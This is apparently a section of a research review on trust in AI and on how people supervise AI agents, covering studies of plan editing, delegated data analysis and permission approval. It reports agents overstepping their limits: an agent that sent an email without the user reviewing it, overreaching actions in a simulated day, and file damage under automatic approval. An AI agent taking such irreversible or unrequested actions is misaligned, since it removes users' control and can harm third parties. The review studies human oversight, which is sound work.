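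Changes over time also fit poorly with the comparison between countries. Employees in emerging economies are 18 points more likely than those in advanced ones to trust AI at work, and 23 points more likely to use it there. If trust had caused the difference in use, the 9-point fall in willingness to rely on AI between 2022 and 2024 should have reduced use at work by 11 or 12 points, other things being equal. Instead, use rose by 13 points. ChatGPT appeared and AI tools became cheaper and better, and these changes outweighed whatever effect trust had.

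To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to follow the same people over time to see whether their trust rises before or after they start using AI more. Better still, they could give a randomly chosen group a reason to trust AI more, such as an independent safety certificate, and record how many start using it and for which tasks. In the Melbourne survey, four in five people said safeguards such as independent checks and human oversight would make them more willing to trust an AI system. They were predicting their own response, however, and many of them already use AI without any such assurance.

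## What changes when AI agents act on a user's behalf?

In most experiments on trust and reliance, a system gives an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. An *AI agent* plans a task, carries out the steps with tools such as a web browser or a database, and may report back only at the end. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports that people who use its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

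Suppose the analyst at the insurance company asks an agent for her report on last quarter's claims. It looks up the claims, deletes duplicates, calculates the totals, writes thirty pages and emails them to her manager. Errors can build up along the way. If every step is equally likely to succeed, the steps are independent, and one failure spoils the result, then:

chance that the task succeeds = (chance that one step succeeds)^(number of steps)

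If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Real agents can do better because they can test their work and fix mistakes. Even so, someone who knows a system only from its short answers could easily overestimate how well it handles long tasks.

The analyst must also decide what the agent may do. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, so she makes dozens of small decisions before she sees any result. Some actions, such as deleting the original records, do damage that doesn't show in the finished report, and some, such as sending the email, can't be undone. Checking all thirty pages of the report could take her as long as writing them. Respondents to the survey by Wheeler and colleagues often wanted to stay involved while agents did much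 of the work, but staying involved helps only if people notice when something is wrong.

### Plans that look right

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent in six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. It ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. The researchers chose three tasks with a good plan and three with a flawed one. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

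Participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct result. The published averages imply that, among those who could not edit plans, about 87% trusted the good plans and about 87% trusted the flawed ones, so they apparently could not tell the two apart.

Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The plan for paying a credit card bill was flawed, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time without human help. The plan for a trip to Japan was good, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not fit the instructions. So a user who judges a plan correctly may still misjudge what the agent will do with it.

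The table shows how often the result was correct in three of the tasks and on average.

| | Fully automatic | User checks actions | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

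Users improved the results when they could step in where the error occurred. The plan for the currency task put both trades into one step, so the agent made only one of them, and users could fix this only by editing the plan. They could catch the wrong itinerary only by checking the agent's actions. But the plan for the alarms was already good, and people who edited it often made it worse. On average, user involvement had no clear effect on the results. It made the work more demanding and left users less confident, and it did not make their trust more accurate.

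### A finished analysis with a hidden flaw

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* describes a similar problem with a much newer AI model. Ma and colleagues observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, with five each from data science, software engineering, product management and design. Each had 30 minutes to work with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring test, for which applicants had several days.

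The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute. By default, the agent defined "leaving" by certain measures and then predicted it from the same measures. This is like defining risky customers as those with more than three claims, then "predicting" who is risky from their number of claims. The resulting model appears about 90% accurate, but this is not evidence that it can predict who will leave. Of the fifteen participants who submitted a trained model, eleven submitted one with this flaw, and none of the eleven had noticed it.

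The 13 participants who let the agent build the model completed more of the task. Their work contained 68% of the required parts on average, compared with 27% for the six who directed the method themselves. But they scored lower on validity (52% versus 62%), which covered how participants dealt with the missing data and whether they avoided errors like this one.

Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to submit invalid work. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about completion. Only 17 submissions received a validity score, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. The score also left out questions about the model for people who never trained one.

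The link with understanding was stronger. The more involved participants stayed, the better they could explain their own work afterwards (a correlation of 0.73). Two designers submitted complete work but could not answer any of the questions about it. One of them had sent the agent only two messages, one with the task instructions and one asking whether the result met all the requirements.

The time limit probably made this trade-off harder, since people with several days could let the agent finish and then study the result. One data scientist doubted this would work well, because reviewing an analysis that AI built is harder than understanding one's own.

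Participants who trusted AI more before the session did not produce better work, but they were more confident in what they submitted (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53).

Participants' descriptions of how they delegate were only weakly related to their behavior. Before the session, they rated how involved they usually stay, and the researchers rated their actual involvement from recordings. Of the 12 participants with less expertise in data science, seven were less involved than they had said and none were more. Five of the eight experts were more involved than they had said. Participants were describing their usual work, so some may have behaved differently because this task was unfamiliar. But most did not seem to notice the difference, since 16 of the 20 gave the same rating again after the session.

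### Acting without asking

An agent can also do a task well and still upset its user. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The tasks differed in privacy, stakes and whether a mistake could be undone. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

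| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | Moderate | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

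The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 objected. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which people think the agent did the job adequately but regret that it acted without their approval. They suggest that trust falls more when an action is irreversible and affects other people than when the stakes are high.

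The comparison with the graded assignment supports this less well than it seems to. The agent identified the right file but did not submit it, so students could still check before anything irreversible happened. Students also rated the agent least successful on the email (3.70 out of 5, compared with at least 4.30 on the other tasks), which may explain part of the fall in trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which may also have affected the result.

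Poor quality can't explain all the discomfort, though. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file while planning their schedule, although the schedule was useful. The results also fit the experiment by Park and colleagues, in which people were much less willing to let an AI adviser act for them than to consult it.

### Does automatic approval show trust?

Usage records show how people supervise agents in their own work. Claude Code normally asks its user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent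 starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic thinks that people gradually come to trust the agent and shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit. Anthropic acknowledges that some people may simply take time to change the default settings, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, in which case the average would rise even if nobody changed their habits.

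Habit is another explanation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 21% approved them by default. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, "stopped caring" after the requests all turned out to be similar. Trust also mattered, since 57% were more willing to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or time pressure.

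Claude Code users reportedly approve 93% of requests. This rate is a poor measure of how carefully they review requests, because most may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, and 10 of them go beyond what its user wants. A user who rejects exactly those 10 approves 95% of the requests, while one who rejects only 6 of them approves 97%.

To measure carelessness, researchers have to know which requests the user should have rejected. Yan met this condition in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which overstepped its task. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40% of the overreaching ones. They hadn't spent months approving requests, so habit can't be the main reason. Another group, who wrote rules for the agent in advance,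 blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy were more careful in other ways, as would be expected if experienced users had only changed how they supervise. These developers approved actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful with its actions, as 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. The share was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who had not.

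These are self-reports, and 57% of the developers also said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Still, the reports make it doubtful that developers usually make up for automatic approval by supervising the agent more closely in other ways.

Automatic approval can also be sensible without much trust. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission if the agent worked in an isolated environment, where it could do little harm. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its general programming interface are irreversible. The company could not inspect the actions manually for privacy reasons, so it had Claude classify them.

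Automatic approval is often involved when things go wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of approval requests per session. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because people don't report sessions that go well.

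### Which findings about advice carry over

People struggle to recognise plausible mistakes in agents' work, just as they do in advice. Participants trusted flawed plans as often as good ones, and professionals submitted models with a basic error. As with advice, how much people say they trust an agent also seems only weakly related to how much they rely on it, although the best evidence comes from only 20 people.

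Lee and Moray's rule, that people compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves, may also apply to agents. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants with more expertise tended to trust AI more. Yet five of the eight experts directed the agent's method themselves, compared with one of the 12 others. If only trust mattered, the experts would have done this less often than the others, but experts also have more confidence in their own judgement.

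The findings about control carry over less clearly to agents. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust a model's forecasts became more confident in it and chose it more often. In an experiment by He and colleagues, being able to edit an agent's plans or correct its actions did not clearly raise trust in it. But participants had to use the agent, so the experiment didn't test whether control would make people more willing to choose one.

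None of these studies raised or lowered trust while keeping the agent the same, so they can't show whether trust causes people to give agents more permissions. They also didn't test how quickly people learn how reliable an agent is. Learning this may take longer for an agent than for a system that gives single answers, because someone who delegates a week's work may never find out which step went wrong.

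Making advice easier to check reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, and there are hints that the same could work for agents. Wu and colleagues found that developers who looked at a line-by-line comparison of the agent's changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though these developers may have been more careful to begin with. Permission requests often don't offer anything comparable. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the request showed the user a command but not what it would do to their files.
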